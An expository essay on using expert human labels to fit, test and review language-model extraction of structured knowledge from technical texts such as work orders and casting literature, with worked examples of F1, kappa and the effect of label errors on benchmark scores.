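# Human-labelled data as a safeguard for language-model output in technical fields

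## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, programs trained on huge bodies of text to predict what comes next, have become a common tool for turning technical writing into databases. An engineer can give a model thousands of repair notes, incident reports or journal articles and get back statements in a fixed form that other software can search and count. One argument holds that human experts' judgements should back these statements. On this view, expert judgements fit the output to its field and make it safer to use, partly because someone can then be held accountable for it.

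*Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) gives an example of the 40-character notes from which plants try to learn why their machines fail: "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". A technician at a rice mill typed it into the work-order system after changing a part. Someone who knows the mill can easily expand it to "parboiling section, dryer elevator, bearing changed". A language model can do that too, but it may then record the order's failure mode as "bearing wear". A reliability engineer who later counts failure modes to decide which spares to stock will count one more worn bearing, and will probably never open the original note.

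The note has no mention of wear, though. The bearing may have worn out, but it may also have seized for lack of grease, or the technician may have replaced it on schedule. Raj ran one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on 399 invented work orders designed to be as messy as real ones. Some were labelled "Preventive" although something had broken, and the model repeatedly took the label literally and recorded the failure as planned work. When the system let the model overrule hand-written rules, 99 failures disappeared from the database, and the system answered 21 of 28 diagnostic questions correctly, down from 23.

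### Triples and ontologies

Databases of this kind hold structured knowledge, meaning statements in a fixed form that software can query, such as tables, ontologies and triples. In *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence*, Mealey, Karr and colleagues (2025) worked with accident and incident reports from the US Federal Aviation Administration, where they say trends are scattered over thousands of disconnected records and partly hidden by industry shorthand. They point out that structured data is much easier to search, analyse and verify. Some engineering methods need knowledge in a particular form. According to *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026), a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a machine can fail, needs a defensible account of the failed item, the failure mode, the mechanism, the effect and the existing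 controls.

The smallest unit is the triple. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a draft standard from the body that maintains the web's technical specifications, a triple consists of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "this order, has failure mode, bearing wear". To assert a triple is to claim that the relation holds. The standard also lets a database hold a triple without asserting it, so the database can record Bob's claim that Alice's surname is Liddell and leave open whether Bob is right. Raj's system uses this distinction. Each statement that the software extracts starts as "proposed", with a confidence score and the exact words behind it, and appears in the exported database as an assertion only after a person has verified it.

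The ontology, a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations allowed between them, determines which triples make sense. *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Le, Abel and Gouspillou, 2026) takes this idea from a 1993 paper by Thomas Gruber. The rice mill's ontology is small, with 26 components, 20 failure modes, 13 root causes, 10 actions and 9 symptoms. It allows "belt slippage" only where the component is a belt, which rules out some nonsensical triples. No ontology can determine whether a particular bearing wore out, since both answers are well formed.

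### Whose labels

An expert label is a judgement that a person trained in the field has recorded, such as that a phrase names a casting defect, that an order describes a failure, or that a temperature controls a particular solidification time. Crowd labels come from people recruited for small paid tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without training in the subject. Crowd workers can tell whether a product review is favourable, but few could tell whether a gearbox is leaking oil because its breather has choked, one of the faults in Raj's invented data.

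The difference between crowd workers and experts matters because much of the early research comparing people with models used crowd workers, and outperforming them does not show that a model can outperform an expert such as a metallurgist. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recounts that researchers first compared models with individual crowd workers, and the models often did better. The models also held up well against crowd projects with monitoring and label cleaning. As models took over the simpler work, researchers turned to annotation that needs an expert, and to how best to use limited expert time.

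The distinction between expert and novice is not always clear. In *From Prompt to Graph*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to build an ontology of metal casting. Junior experts with basic knowledge of the field wrote the labels, and a domain expert then reviewed them.

### Training, testing and reviewing

Expert labels have three uses. Training labels are given to the model, either through fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired output) or as worked examples in the prompt. Test labels are hidden from the model and used to evaluate its output. In output review, an expert accepts, corrects or rejects a statement the model has already produced.

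Liu and colleagues relied on human judgement for training, testing and final review. Their training set was 173 short texts on casting, in which annotators had marked 538 terms and 321 relations. They held back 30 longer paragraphs, with 590 terms and 481 relations, for testing. Experts then reviewed the candidate triples for the finished ontology, and the project kept 620 relations.

Success in one use of human labels is poor evidence of success in another. A model may score well on its training labels by reproducing them, so that score predicts little about its performance on new text. A good score on hidden test labels describes the output on average but does not show which statements are wrong. A reviewer can check individual statements but sees only what the model wrote, so if the model omitted a failure, there is no statement about it to correct.

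The reviewer also sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system combining language models with expert input, warns that relying heavily on model-made labels can introduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, and so lower label quality. Experts who write test labels from the source text alone avoid this.

### Scoring the model, and the experts

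To score a model, evaluators compare its output with a gold standard, a set of test labels that they treat as correct. Suppose engineers have read a batch of work orders and written down 10 triples. The model, given the same orders, produces 8 triples, of which 6 match. Precision is the share of the output that is right: 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model found: 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

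The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.667, or 66.7%.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that wrote only one of ten triples and got it right would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is about 18%.

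In the casting project, the fine-tuned model produced 407 relation triples, of which 353 matched the 481 in the gold standard. Its precision was therefore 86.7%, its recall 73.4% and its F1 79.5%. Such scores depend on what the researchers choose to count as a match. In the scoring of terms, for example, the model lost a point for "stirring speed" because the label read "secondary stirring speed and timing". Liu and colleagues later reported a relation precision of 93%, based on an expert review of the triples for the finished ontology. By then the researchers had merged synonyms, dropped duplicates and added "is a" links, so the two precision figures cover different sets of triples. The reviewers also judged each triple regardless of whether it appeared in the source text. For both reasons, the rise from 86.7% to 93% does not show that the model improved.

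How a gold standard was made also matters. *Generating Knowledge Graphs by Employing Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) reports running several extraction methods over 26,827 abstracts, which produced 109,105 triples, far too many to check by hand. Five specialists marked 818 of them true or false, and a majority vote decided each case. A gold standard built this way contains only triples that some program produced, so recall measured against it doesn't account for facts that every program missed. For the aviation reports, Mealey and colleagues made gold standards for the things that the text mentions but not for the relations between them.

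Experts disagree with one another too. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two engineers sort 100 work orders into failures and planned work, and each calls 80 of them failures. They agree on 80 orders. Both call 70 of these failures and 10 planned work. If they had assigned the same labels at random, both would have said "failure" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "planned" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each engineer had split the orders evenly between the two labels, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

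Real figures can be around this level even for questions that look simple. In *MuLMS* (2023), a collection of annotated materials science texts, two annotators decided whether a sentence reports a measurement, a qualitative measurement or neither. The second annotator had a doctorate and several years of experience in materials research. Their kappa was 0.592, which is moderate to substantial agreement on a commonly used scale.

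### An early statement of the case

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, studies began to show that it could label simple texts better than crowd workers, and some people wondered whether human labelling had become obsolete. Yang Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, called that idea debatable at best and worrying at worst.

Much of the argument depends on auditing. Human labelling has safeguards, such as spot checks and procedures that let a worker contest a correction. Machine output is so cheap and quick that people might trust it without comparable checks. Liu proposed a separate auditing channel for language models to make them more accountable. This auditing would be difficult because machines make different mistakes from people, and auditors would have to learn to recognise them. Human labels should also give finer control of risk. Separate labels for terrorism,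 racial bias or offensive language let a developer adjust for local rules and see which category has too few examples, which a single combined set of safety examples can hide.

Liu's most concrete proposal concerns calibration. A calibrated model is one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, and Liu suspected that yes-or-no training labels encourage overconfidence. If four of six reviewers call an answer toxic, a developer can preserve their disagreement by recording 67% as the training label instead of only the majority verdict. Liu also wanted people to evaluate models before deployment, because automatic grading of open-ended answers was far from flawless in 2023. He hoped for models that would say "I don't know" and leave the decision to a person.

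This short position paper argues from examples and other people's results. None of its examples measures whether human labels prevented harm, and some suggest that the labels can be unreliable. In safety data published by the AI company Anthropic, Liu found a transcript with instructions for making a Molotov cocktail that had the rating for "rarely harmful", so a model trained on it would treat the answer as good. Image captions from Mechanical Turk differed clearly from gold captions that experts had written under strict quality control. The paper warns that careless labels create "a false sense of security".

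Models of the same class now write training data, compose benchmarks and grade the results. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which introduces a Chinese-language safety benchmark, is a later restatement of the argument and adds that human labels are valuable because they come from outside this process. The paper makes the claim even for annotators who are not formal specialists, so it supports human labels in general more than expert ones.

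Both of these papers are about safety in conversation, so applying their argument to failure tables and ontologies requires care with the word "alignment". Liu uses it in the usual AI sense of making a model helpful, harmless and truthful. Le and colleagues use it for the match between an ontology and the requirements of its domain. Domain alignment, the match between a model's output and a field's own categories, terms and conventions, is separate from alignment with human values, and a model can have either without the other. For example, a model that refuses to help with firebombs may still misclassify a worn bearing as planned maintenance.

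### The six premises

For technical fields, the argument needs six premises.

1. Expert labels fit a model's output to the field. With their help the model writes "bearing wear" where the trade has that category, and connects it to an order by a relation that the ontology allows.
2. Output that agrees with expert labels is more likely to be true than output that does not.
3. Nothing cheaper does the same. The rivals include crowd labels, hand-written rules and labels from other models. In support, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared leading models of its day with human experts on five datasets from three specialised domains, and the models fell short. Each new generation of models reopens the question.
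4. Labels let people find errors and put a bound on how many remain. An engineer who checks a sample of triples can estimate the error rate in the rest.
5. Finding and bounding errors reduces harm, such as a missed fault or a wrong repair.
6. Labels give someone who can answer for each statement, a named person who has to justify it to people who can question it and impose consequences. Raj's system, for example, stores the verifier's name and the time of the decision with each fact.

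These premises can fail separately. Labels could give the output the right vocabulary while leaving many statements false, so the step from fit to truth is a separate premise. The safety claim depends on both premises 4 and 5, because somebody has to find the errors and finding them has to change what happens to the machine. Premise 6 could hold even if premise 2 did not, since an engineer can answer for a statement that turns out to be wrong.

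Training labels mostly affect the model's fit, while test labels mostly affect the estimate of remaining errors. Someone who wrote either kind of label may never have seen the triple about the dryer elevator, but a technician who verified it in review has.

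## How expert labels fit a model to a technical field

The first of the six premises, that expert labels fit a model's output to its field, is the easiest to test. Researchers can hold back some labelled texts and compare how a model scores on them with and without training on the other labels.

Technical fields need many small choices about terminology. Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026), in *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, point out that one battery material can appear as "lithium cobalt oxide", "LCO" or "LiCoO2", and that "strength" may mean yield, ultimate or compressive strength. A database needs one name for the compound and one meaning for the property, so somebody has to choose them, and expert labels record those choices.

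### How a label changes the output

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Experts' answers can be used to fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, or added to its prompt as worked examples. Both methods shift the probabilities towards the answers that experts wrote.

In the casting project of Liu and colleagues, each item for fine-tuning had three parts: instructions, a text, and the experts' annotation of that text as the desired reply. Training software measures how improbable the model finds the experts' reply:

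loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here x is the instructions and the text, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. Suppose the experts wrote "processed by" as the relation between an alloy and semisolid casting, and the model gives those words a probability of 0.2. They add −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, they add only about 0.2. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Liu and colleagues went through their training set three times and adjusted the parameters after every item. They trained one model to mark terms and another to relate them.

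Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without retraining all of its parameters. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, froze the original parameters of several small models and trained a small set of added ones, equal to between 2.4% and 3.9% of the original number. Whether or not all the parameters are retrained, the change is lasting and can have side effects, such as weakening a model's safety training.

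Worked examples in a prompt guide the model without changing its parameters. The prompt contains the instructions, then several annotated texts, then the new text, which the model annotates in the same way. Nothing carries over to the next request, so every prompt has to include examples again, but an engineer can change the examples without another training run.

Since a prompt has limited room, somebody also has to choose the examples. Liu and colleagues chose 16 afresh for each test paragraph. An embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, placed texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then compared the lists by cosine similarity:

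cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The software put the 16 highest-scoring training texts into the prompt. When the task was to find relations, it added each text's terms to the front of the text before comparing, so a paragraph about alloys and moulds would tend to retrieve examples on the same subjects.

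Retrieval can miss a rare convention. The casting annotators had marked only seven pairs of synonyms in the training texts, such as "melting point" and "melting temperature", and few appeared in any given prompt. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model found one of the 22 synonym pairs in the test paragraphs. After fine-tuning on the whole training set, it found 10.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples

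The casting labels depended on annotation rules as well as knowledge of casting. An expert first set six top concepts: materials, casting processes, product properties, casting parameters, defects and equipment. Annotators assigned each term to one of these. Under their rules, the subject of a triple is whichever term comes first in the text. The relation between an alloy and semisolid casting is therefore "processed by" if the alloy comes first and "processes" if the casting process does. Common relations had fixed names, such as "parent of" and "affects". For the others, annotators took the verb from the text.

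Liu and colleagues used these labels as examples for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to fine-tune it. The 173 training texts had one to three sentences each, while the 30 test paragraphs had at least six. Ten of the test paragraphs came directly from the original literature, so the model was tested on longer and less tidy writing than the training texts.

| | With 16 examples | After fine-tuning |
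|---|---|---|
| Terms produced (gold standard: 590) | 421 | 551 |
| Terms that matched | 336 | 517 |
| Term precision | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| Term recall | 56.9% | 87.6% |
| Term F1 | 66.4% | 90.6% |
| Relations produced (gold standard: 481) | 424 | 407 |
| Relations that matched | 271 | 353 |
| Relation precision | 63.9% | 86.7% |
| Relation recall | 56.3% | 73.4% |
| Relation F1 | 59.9% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning scored 24 F1 points higher than prompting on terms and almost 20 points higher on relations. Some of that lead may come from the number of labelled texts, since fine-tuning used all 173 and each prompt used only 16. The researchers gave no margins of error for these scores, but a difference of 181 matching terms is unlikely to be due to chance.

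The project reports a precision of 77.3% for terms and 79.5% for relations for the model without labelled examples, but these figures are not comparable with those for the other two set-ups. The unaided model returned lists with no positions in the text, so the researchers could not match them against the gold standard and could measure only precision. Experts judged the lists directly and could accept any sensible answer, whereas the other two set-ups had to reproduce the annotators' choices. The higher figure for relations, compared with 63.9% with examples, therefore does not show that the model did better without them.

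Precision also doesn't show how few items the unaided model listed. It listed 142 terms, compared with 590 in the gold standard, and 36 relations, compared with 481. Even if every item had been right, the lists would have covered at most 24% of the terms and 7% of the relations. This comparison is rough, because the model's list may name a term once that the annotators marked in several places. The model was also not wholly unaided, since the researchers had used the training texts to refine its prompt. The project therefore shows that fine-tuning worked better than giving the model examples, but not how much either method improved on a model with no labels.

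An older experiment does have a baseline on the same scale. In *Large Language Models for Failure Mode Classification*, Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, observations from maintenance work orders, such as "spraying out slurry", and asked it to identify the failure mode. A domain expert had labelled each observation with one of 22 codes from ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data. The researchers used 502 labelled observations for training, 62 for validation and 62 for testing.

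Without a list of codes, the model answered "Leakage" in one place and "Leaking" in another. With the list, it still invented codes, such as "Fail to open" for "sticking shu". Its micro-F1 (F1 computed over all decisions pooled together) was 0.46. Fine-tuning raised that to 0.81, while an older type of text classifier trained on the same pairs scored 0.60. Worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

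Of the roughly 22 additional test items that the tuned model got right, at least 15 were in one category, "minor in-service problems", which covered 17 of the 62 test items. Tuning raised the F1 score on this category from 0.11 to 1.00. The category's name gives an outsider little idea of which faults the labeller would call minor, but the training pairs included many examples. The tuned model got none of the five test items in "fail to function" and "low output" right.

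Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category so that rare ones count as much as common ones, accordingly rose much less, from 0.53 to 0.62. Even that figure is uncertain, because seven of the 18 categories in the test set had only one item, so a single answer could move macro-F1 by more than five points. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete, so the size of the gain is now only of historical interest.

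Newer general-purpose models still trail fine-tuned ones when they get no examples. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five open models, with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, to name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence, and compared them with the general commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopaedia text, the best tuned model averaged an F1 of 0.844, and one with half a billion parameters averaged 0.828. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.662. RoBERTa, an older classifier with 125 million parameters, reached 0.826 after training on each benchmark, so the advantage did not depend on using a modern generative model.

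The set-up favoured the tuned models in several ways. The commercial models received the list of permitted relations but no examples, and ran at their default reasoning settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. An answer counted only if it matched the label exactly. The best tuned model had two examples in each prompt, although a version with none still averaged 0.821. Training runs used up to 200,000 items, far more than a group of metallurgists could label, and some of the labels came from matching text to existing databases instead of from annotators. On one benchmark the relation followed entirely from the types of the two things it linked, so a lookup table would have scored 100%. The comparison shows that task-specific labels can outweigh a large difference in scale, but it does not show what a few hundred expert labels would do for a current model in an engineering field.

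### When there are too few labels for fine-tuning

A field can often supply only a few examples. In *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026) worked on materials for fusion reactors, where radiation creates defects by knocking atoms out of place. Their ontology of these defects has 14 classes and 38 properties. They asked six openly available models to turn passages from five articles into small graphs of connected triples, such as one linking iron to a type of defect and the energy needed to form it.

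The experts had to make or check each example by hand, and the project had 15, which the researchers judged too few for fine-tuning. Fourteen paired a passage with its graph, and the other was a passage with nothing to extract, included to show the model that it could decline. The researchers kept another 111 passages for testing.

Scoring a graph is harder than scoring a list of terms, since a model can get most of a graph right and misplace one link. Sbodio and colleagues counted the cost of the edits (adding, deleting or replacing items and links) that would turn the model's graph into the experts' graph. They divided it by the cost of deleting the model's graph and building the experts' from nothing:

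normalised distance = cost of repairing the model's graph / (cost of deleting it + cost of building the experts' graph)

If the edit cost is 8 for deleting the model's graph, 12 for building the right one and 4 for repairing the model's graph, the distance is 4/(8 + 12), or 0.2. When a passage counted as a success if its distance was within 0.2, the best set-up without examples succeeded on 36.0% of passages and the best with examples on 67.6%. With a threshold of 0.1, the best success rates were 15.3% without examples and 45.9% with them.

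The researchers picked these winners from 168 combinations of model and prompt by their scores on the test passages, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results. But examples also helped without this selection. The 72 combinations with examples did significantly better than the 72 without at every threshold the researchers tried.

Without the 15 examples, gpt-oss-120b, the model that Raj used on the rice mill's work orders, scored exactly 12.6% in every set-up that gave it the ontology in standard triple notation. Fourteen of the 111 test passages, also 12.6%, contained nothing to extract, so the model most likely succeeded on those and almost nothing else. With the examples, it scored between 57.7% and 63.1% at the looser threshold. But it also reached 34.2% with no examples when the researchers supplied the same ontology, with its list of known materials and defects, in a more compact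 notation. A good part of the failure was therefore in the form of the answers, which the examples seem to have shown the model, and some of that could be fixed without any expert's help.

In other fields, a few examples have matched fine-tuning. *IntLawNER* (2026), a benchmark for marking terms in international-law texts, reports that five examples raised the micro-F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.723 to 0.871. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a smaller model fine-tuned on the training set, scored 0.849. The largest gains were on "soft law", the legal term for instruments that are not strictly binding, where Sonnet's F1 rose from 0.098 to 0.600. Fine-tuning's large lead in the casting project therefore does not hold in every field. It may depend on the strength of the model given the examples.

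Adding examples does not always help. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which tests extraction from noisy documents, found that the effect varied by model and did not rise steadily with the number of examples. Changing which three examples were used also changed the scores of two small models, so a result from a single set of examples may partly reflect that set.

### Facts or conventions

A model could learn new facts about the field from labels, or it could learn the experts' conventions for naming things, marking where a term ends, and categorizing doubtful cases. Premise 1 requires only that the model learn the conventions, but a reader who sees F1 rise by 24 points may assume that the model understands casting better.

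The model's casting errors seem to come mostly from not following the labelling conventions. With 16 examples, it recognised the same relation each time but called it "processed by", "produced by" or "used in", although the training labels always used "processed by". Fine-tuning made the names much more consistent.

That consistency also led to errors. The fine-tuned model produced 54 relation triples that did not match the gold standard, and in 17 of them it had swapped one relation name for another. One test sentence explained that cast iron is cheap and flows well but may lack mechanical strength. The annotators recorded the relation as "lacks", a name that never occurred in the training labels. The model followed the vocabulary it had learned rather than the sentence and wrote "has property", which was common in those labels. Liu and colleagues remark that such errors often kept the meaning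 of the text, but this one reversed it. An engineer using the database would read that cast iron has mechanical strength, when the source says it may lack it.

In a more direct test, Christou and Tsoumakas trained one of their models further on about 80 million tokens of unlabelled literary text before fine-tuning it on relations in fiction. If the model had lacked information about novels, this extra training should have helped, but F1 rose only from 0.740 to 0.742 on one collection and stayed at 0.912 on the other. The gain over the commercial systems came from the labels. However, they tested only one model this way, and its original training data probably included many of the same novels.

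The same collection shows that a model can benefit from learning an annotator's conventions even when the annotator is another model and some of its labels break the rules. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, labelled the collection with 137 relations, although only 48 were permitted. The best comparable tuned model scored 0.749 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.324. When the researchers removed the relations that weren't permitted, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.440, while the tuned model's barely changed. On the other literary benchmark, which has human annotations, the scores were much closer, at 0.917 and 0.832.

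Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, observe that even people with ample background knowledge annotate differently until written guidelines settle the ambiguous cases. In one biomedical collection, the gold standard marks "anemia" as a disease when it appears in a list of a syndrome's features, but the models tended to skip it there as a mere symptom. A model could know a great deal about anaemia and still make this error, because the correct label depends on the collection's conventions. *Goldsmith* (2026) similarly treats examples in a prompt as evidence of how the task is defined, and asks developers to select and validate them accordingly.

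The broadest evidence comes from *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), which took 24 recent papers on language processing and replaced each paper's own model with Jev, a commercial model that takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no training. It did worse on 34 of 46 test sets, and the researchers traced the main cause in 18 of those to a labelling convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev took the name literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Training labels mattered less where the label names were clear. Jev sorted papers into 53 scientific subjects with 79% accuracy, against 70% for the original paper's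 method. The figure of 18 is approximate, because a language model drafted the diagnoses of Jev's weaker results and one of the researchers checked them, with a kappa of 0.67.

Labels can also teach a model about the subject itself, not only about house style. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to find the governing storey of a structure from a written description. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which was given 32 worked examples and did no better than a formula about 30 lines long. Which storey governs doesn't depend on house style, so the model must have learned something about how structures behave. However, it learned from about 4,000 labelled structures, more than most groups of experts could label, and the labels were computed rather than supplied by experts.

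In the casting, failure-mode and irradiated-materials projects, the training and test labels came from the same annotation effort, so a model scores better if it learns the annotators' conventions, including any arbitrary or mistaken ones. The overlap is greater in the irradiated-materials benchmark, because a language model drafted the test graphs with the 15 examples in its prompt, and experts then corrected the drafts. Any quirks the experts left in would favour models that saw the same examples. Test labels from a second group of experts, working from the ontology alone, could show how much of the gain remains with different annotators.

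Expert labels are still useful to a plant that already counts failures under the code "minor in-service problems", because it needs a model that uses the code as its engineers do. But the benefit is partly local. A model tuned to one plant's labels may fit a neighbouring plant badly if the engineers there apply the code differently, even if both plants run the same pumps.

### Stronger models and fuller instructions

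If labels mainly convey conventions, they may become less necessary, because better models might guess more of those conventions or someone might write them down.

Newer models have sometimes made fine-tuning older ones less useful. In *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, from 61.7% to 79.4%. A version of its successor, LLaMA-3, about a ninth of the size, reached 76.6% without tuning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.1% without tuning, but the labels were corrected versions of its own drafts, which may have inflated its score.

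Newer versions of a model seem to correct some kinds of error and not others. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors due to the model from errors due to the task, such as categories with unclear boundaries. Between an older and a newer version of a model, task-driven errors changed by less than 1% on each of four tasks. Similarly, even a very capable model can't work out a rule that the annotators made up and the prompt never mentions. Results on the international-law benchmark are consistent with this. Five examples raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.793 to 0.873 and the newer Opus 4.7 from 0.767 to 0.842, so the newer version started no higher and gained about as much from the examples.

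Fine-tuned models also kept a lead in autumn 2026. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) compared fine-tuned models of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters with a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger commercial model. Both small models scored higher on every criterion, and their lead was largest when an answer had to mark the exact stretch of text. Where such a stretch begins and ends is often a matter of convention. Before tuning, the smaller model could not produce readable output for at least 75% of the items. Although this study covered grammar rather than engineering, the pattern resembles the casting project's, where the tuned model lost points for cutting long terms short.

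Written guidelines close part of the gap between a model's labels and those of experts. Kim and colleagues put the full annotation guidelines for three biomedical collections into the prompts of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The guidelines improved agreement with the gold standard, and models built for step-by-step reasoning followed them better. The researchers then had a model compare its own annotations with expert labels on ten documents, find the most frequent kind of disagreement and draft a new rule. The rules helped on a separate set of 100 documents but left considerable room for improvement. Smaller models followed the refined guidelines erratically and did not consistently improve.

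Šuppa and Kopčan measured how much the written conventions contribute. They isolated 65 sentences that state a convention and added them to the basic questions, which raised scores by 2.5 points on average. A full search for better questions, which used labelled data to test many wordings, added 14.4 points. Unstated conventions therefore cause some of the shortfall, but writing each one down in a sentence achieves only a small part of the gain available from labelled data.

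In the same experiment, with 500 training labels and a validation set, better questions in the prompt, together with calibration, closed a median 72% of the gap between the untrained model and the original papers' methods. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the same labels closed 97%. The 72% does not show that instructions make labels unnecessary, because labelled cases were needed to find out which instructions worked.

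Choosing the right entry from a large technical catalogue remains difficult without training labels. In one of the 46 test sets, the task is to identify which of 737 known attack techniques a security text describes. Jev was given a description of every technique, but its first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for a method trained on labelled examples.

Some projects now use no expert training labels. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, GPT-5.4 labelled 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines. Assessors reviewed 800 records and approved 94.8% of the system codes, which came from an established industry scheme, and 77.5% of the failure modes. They approved a specific failure mode unless the record contradicted it, which is more lenient than requiring a match with a gold standard. The model had also created the failure-mode categories from batches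 of the same records. The approval rate can show whether the labels suit the records, but not whether reliability engineers would have divided the failures the same way.

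## Whether agreement with experts means being correct

The second premise is that output is more likely to be true when it agrees with expert labels. Learning a field's conventions doesn't guarantee this, because the labels can be wrong.

Several groups have recently gone back over well-known gold standards, and many of them found faults in more than a third of the items.

### Slips, disagreements and ambiguous questions

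A slip is a mistake that the labeller would admit on a second look. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. One question concerns four stars that two observers, moving relative to each other, see at different angles. It asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The answer key gave −√2. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative, and the key must be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question's author got the algebra right but the final arithmetic wrong. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

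Competent experts can also disagree. Another question in the exam is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and the main model accepts each one with probability min(1, P_main / P_draft), where P_main and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give that token. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. In theory the rate is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal. The question's author answered "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for the two roles and the rounding differs slightly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treated this as an error and changed the answer to 1. An engineer who had run the check on real hardware might still defend the original.

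Some questions have no single correct answer because they leave out a convention. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, was to find the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a standard model of interacting magnetic spins, with all coupling strengths set to 1. Some physicists write this model with Pauli matrices, σ, and others with spin operators, S = σ/2. Each energy term is a product of two of these, so using spin operators gives an energy a quarter as large. The question did not state which convention to use, and Ansari and colleagues' reviewer had to add it.

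Correcting the answer key is enough to fix a careless error, but an ambiguous question needs rewriting. When experts disagree about the answer, a new key may only replace one person's judgement with another's.

### What label errors do to scores

Take yes-or-no labels, such as whether a work order describes a failure. Let *a* be the share of items on which the model is right and *e* the share on which the label is wrong, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items. It also matches when both are wrong, on a share (1 − a)e, because with only two options two wrong answers are always the same. So:

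measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, with independent errors | 98% | 90.3% |
| Perfect | 100% | 92% |
| Copies the experts' labels, including their errors | 92% | 100% |

The copying model is the worst of the three but gets the best score. A model could behave almost the same way if it learned from training labels that contain the same mistakes as the test labels.

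Label errors that are independent of the models' answers do less damage. The formula can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e), so these errors shrink the gap between two models, by 16% when *e* is 8%, but cannot reverse the models' order if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If correcting the labels changes a ranking by more than chance would, the errors were not independent. Some models may have repeated the labellers' mistakes, or the wrong labels may have been mostly on hard items, where the best models would have gained their lead. For questions with many possible answers, a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong label, so measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

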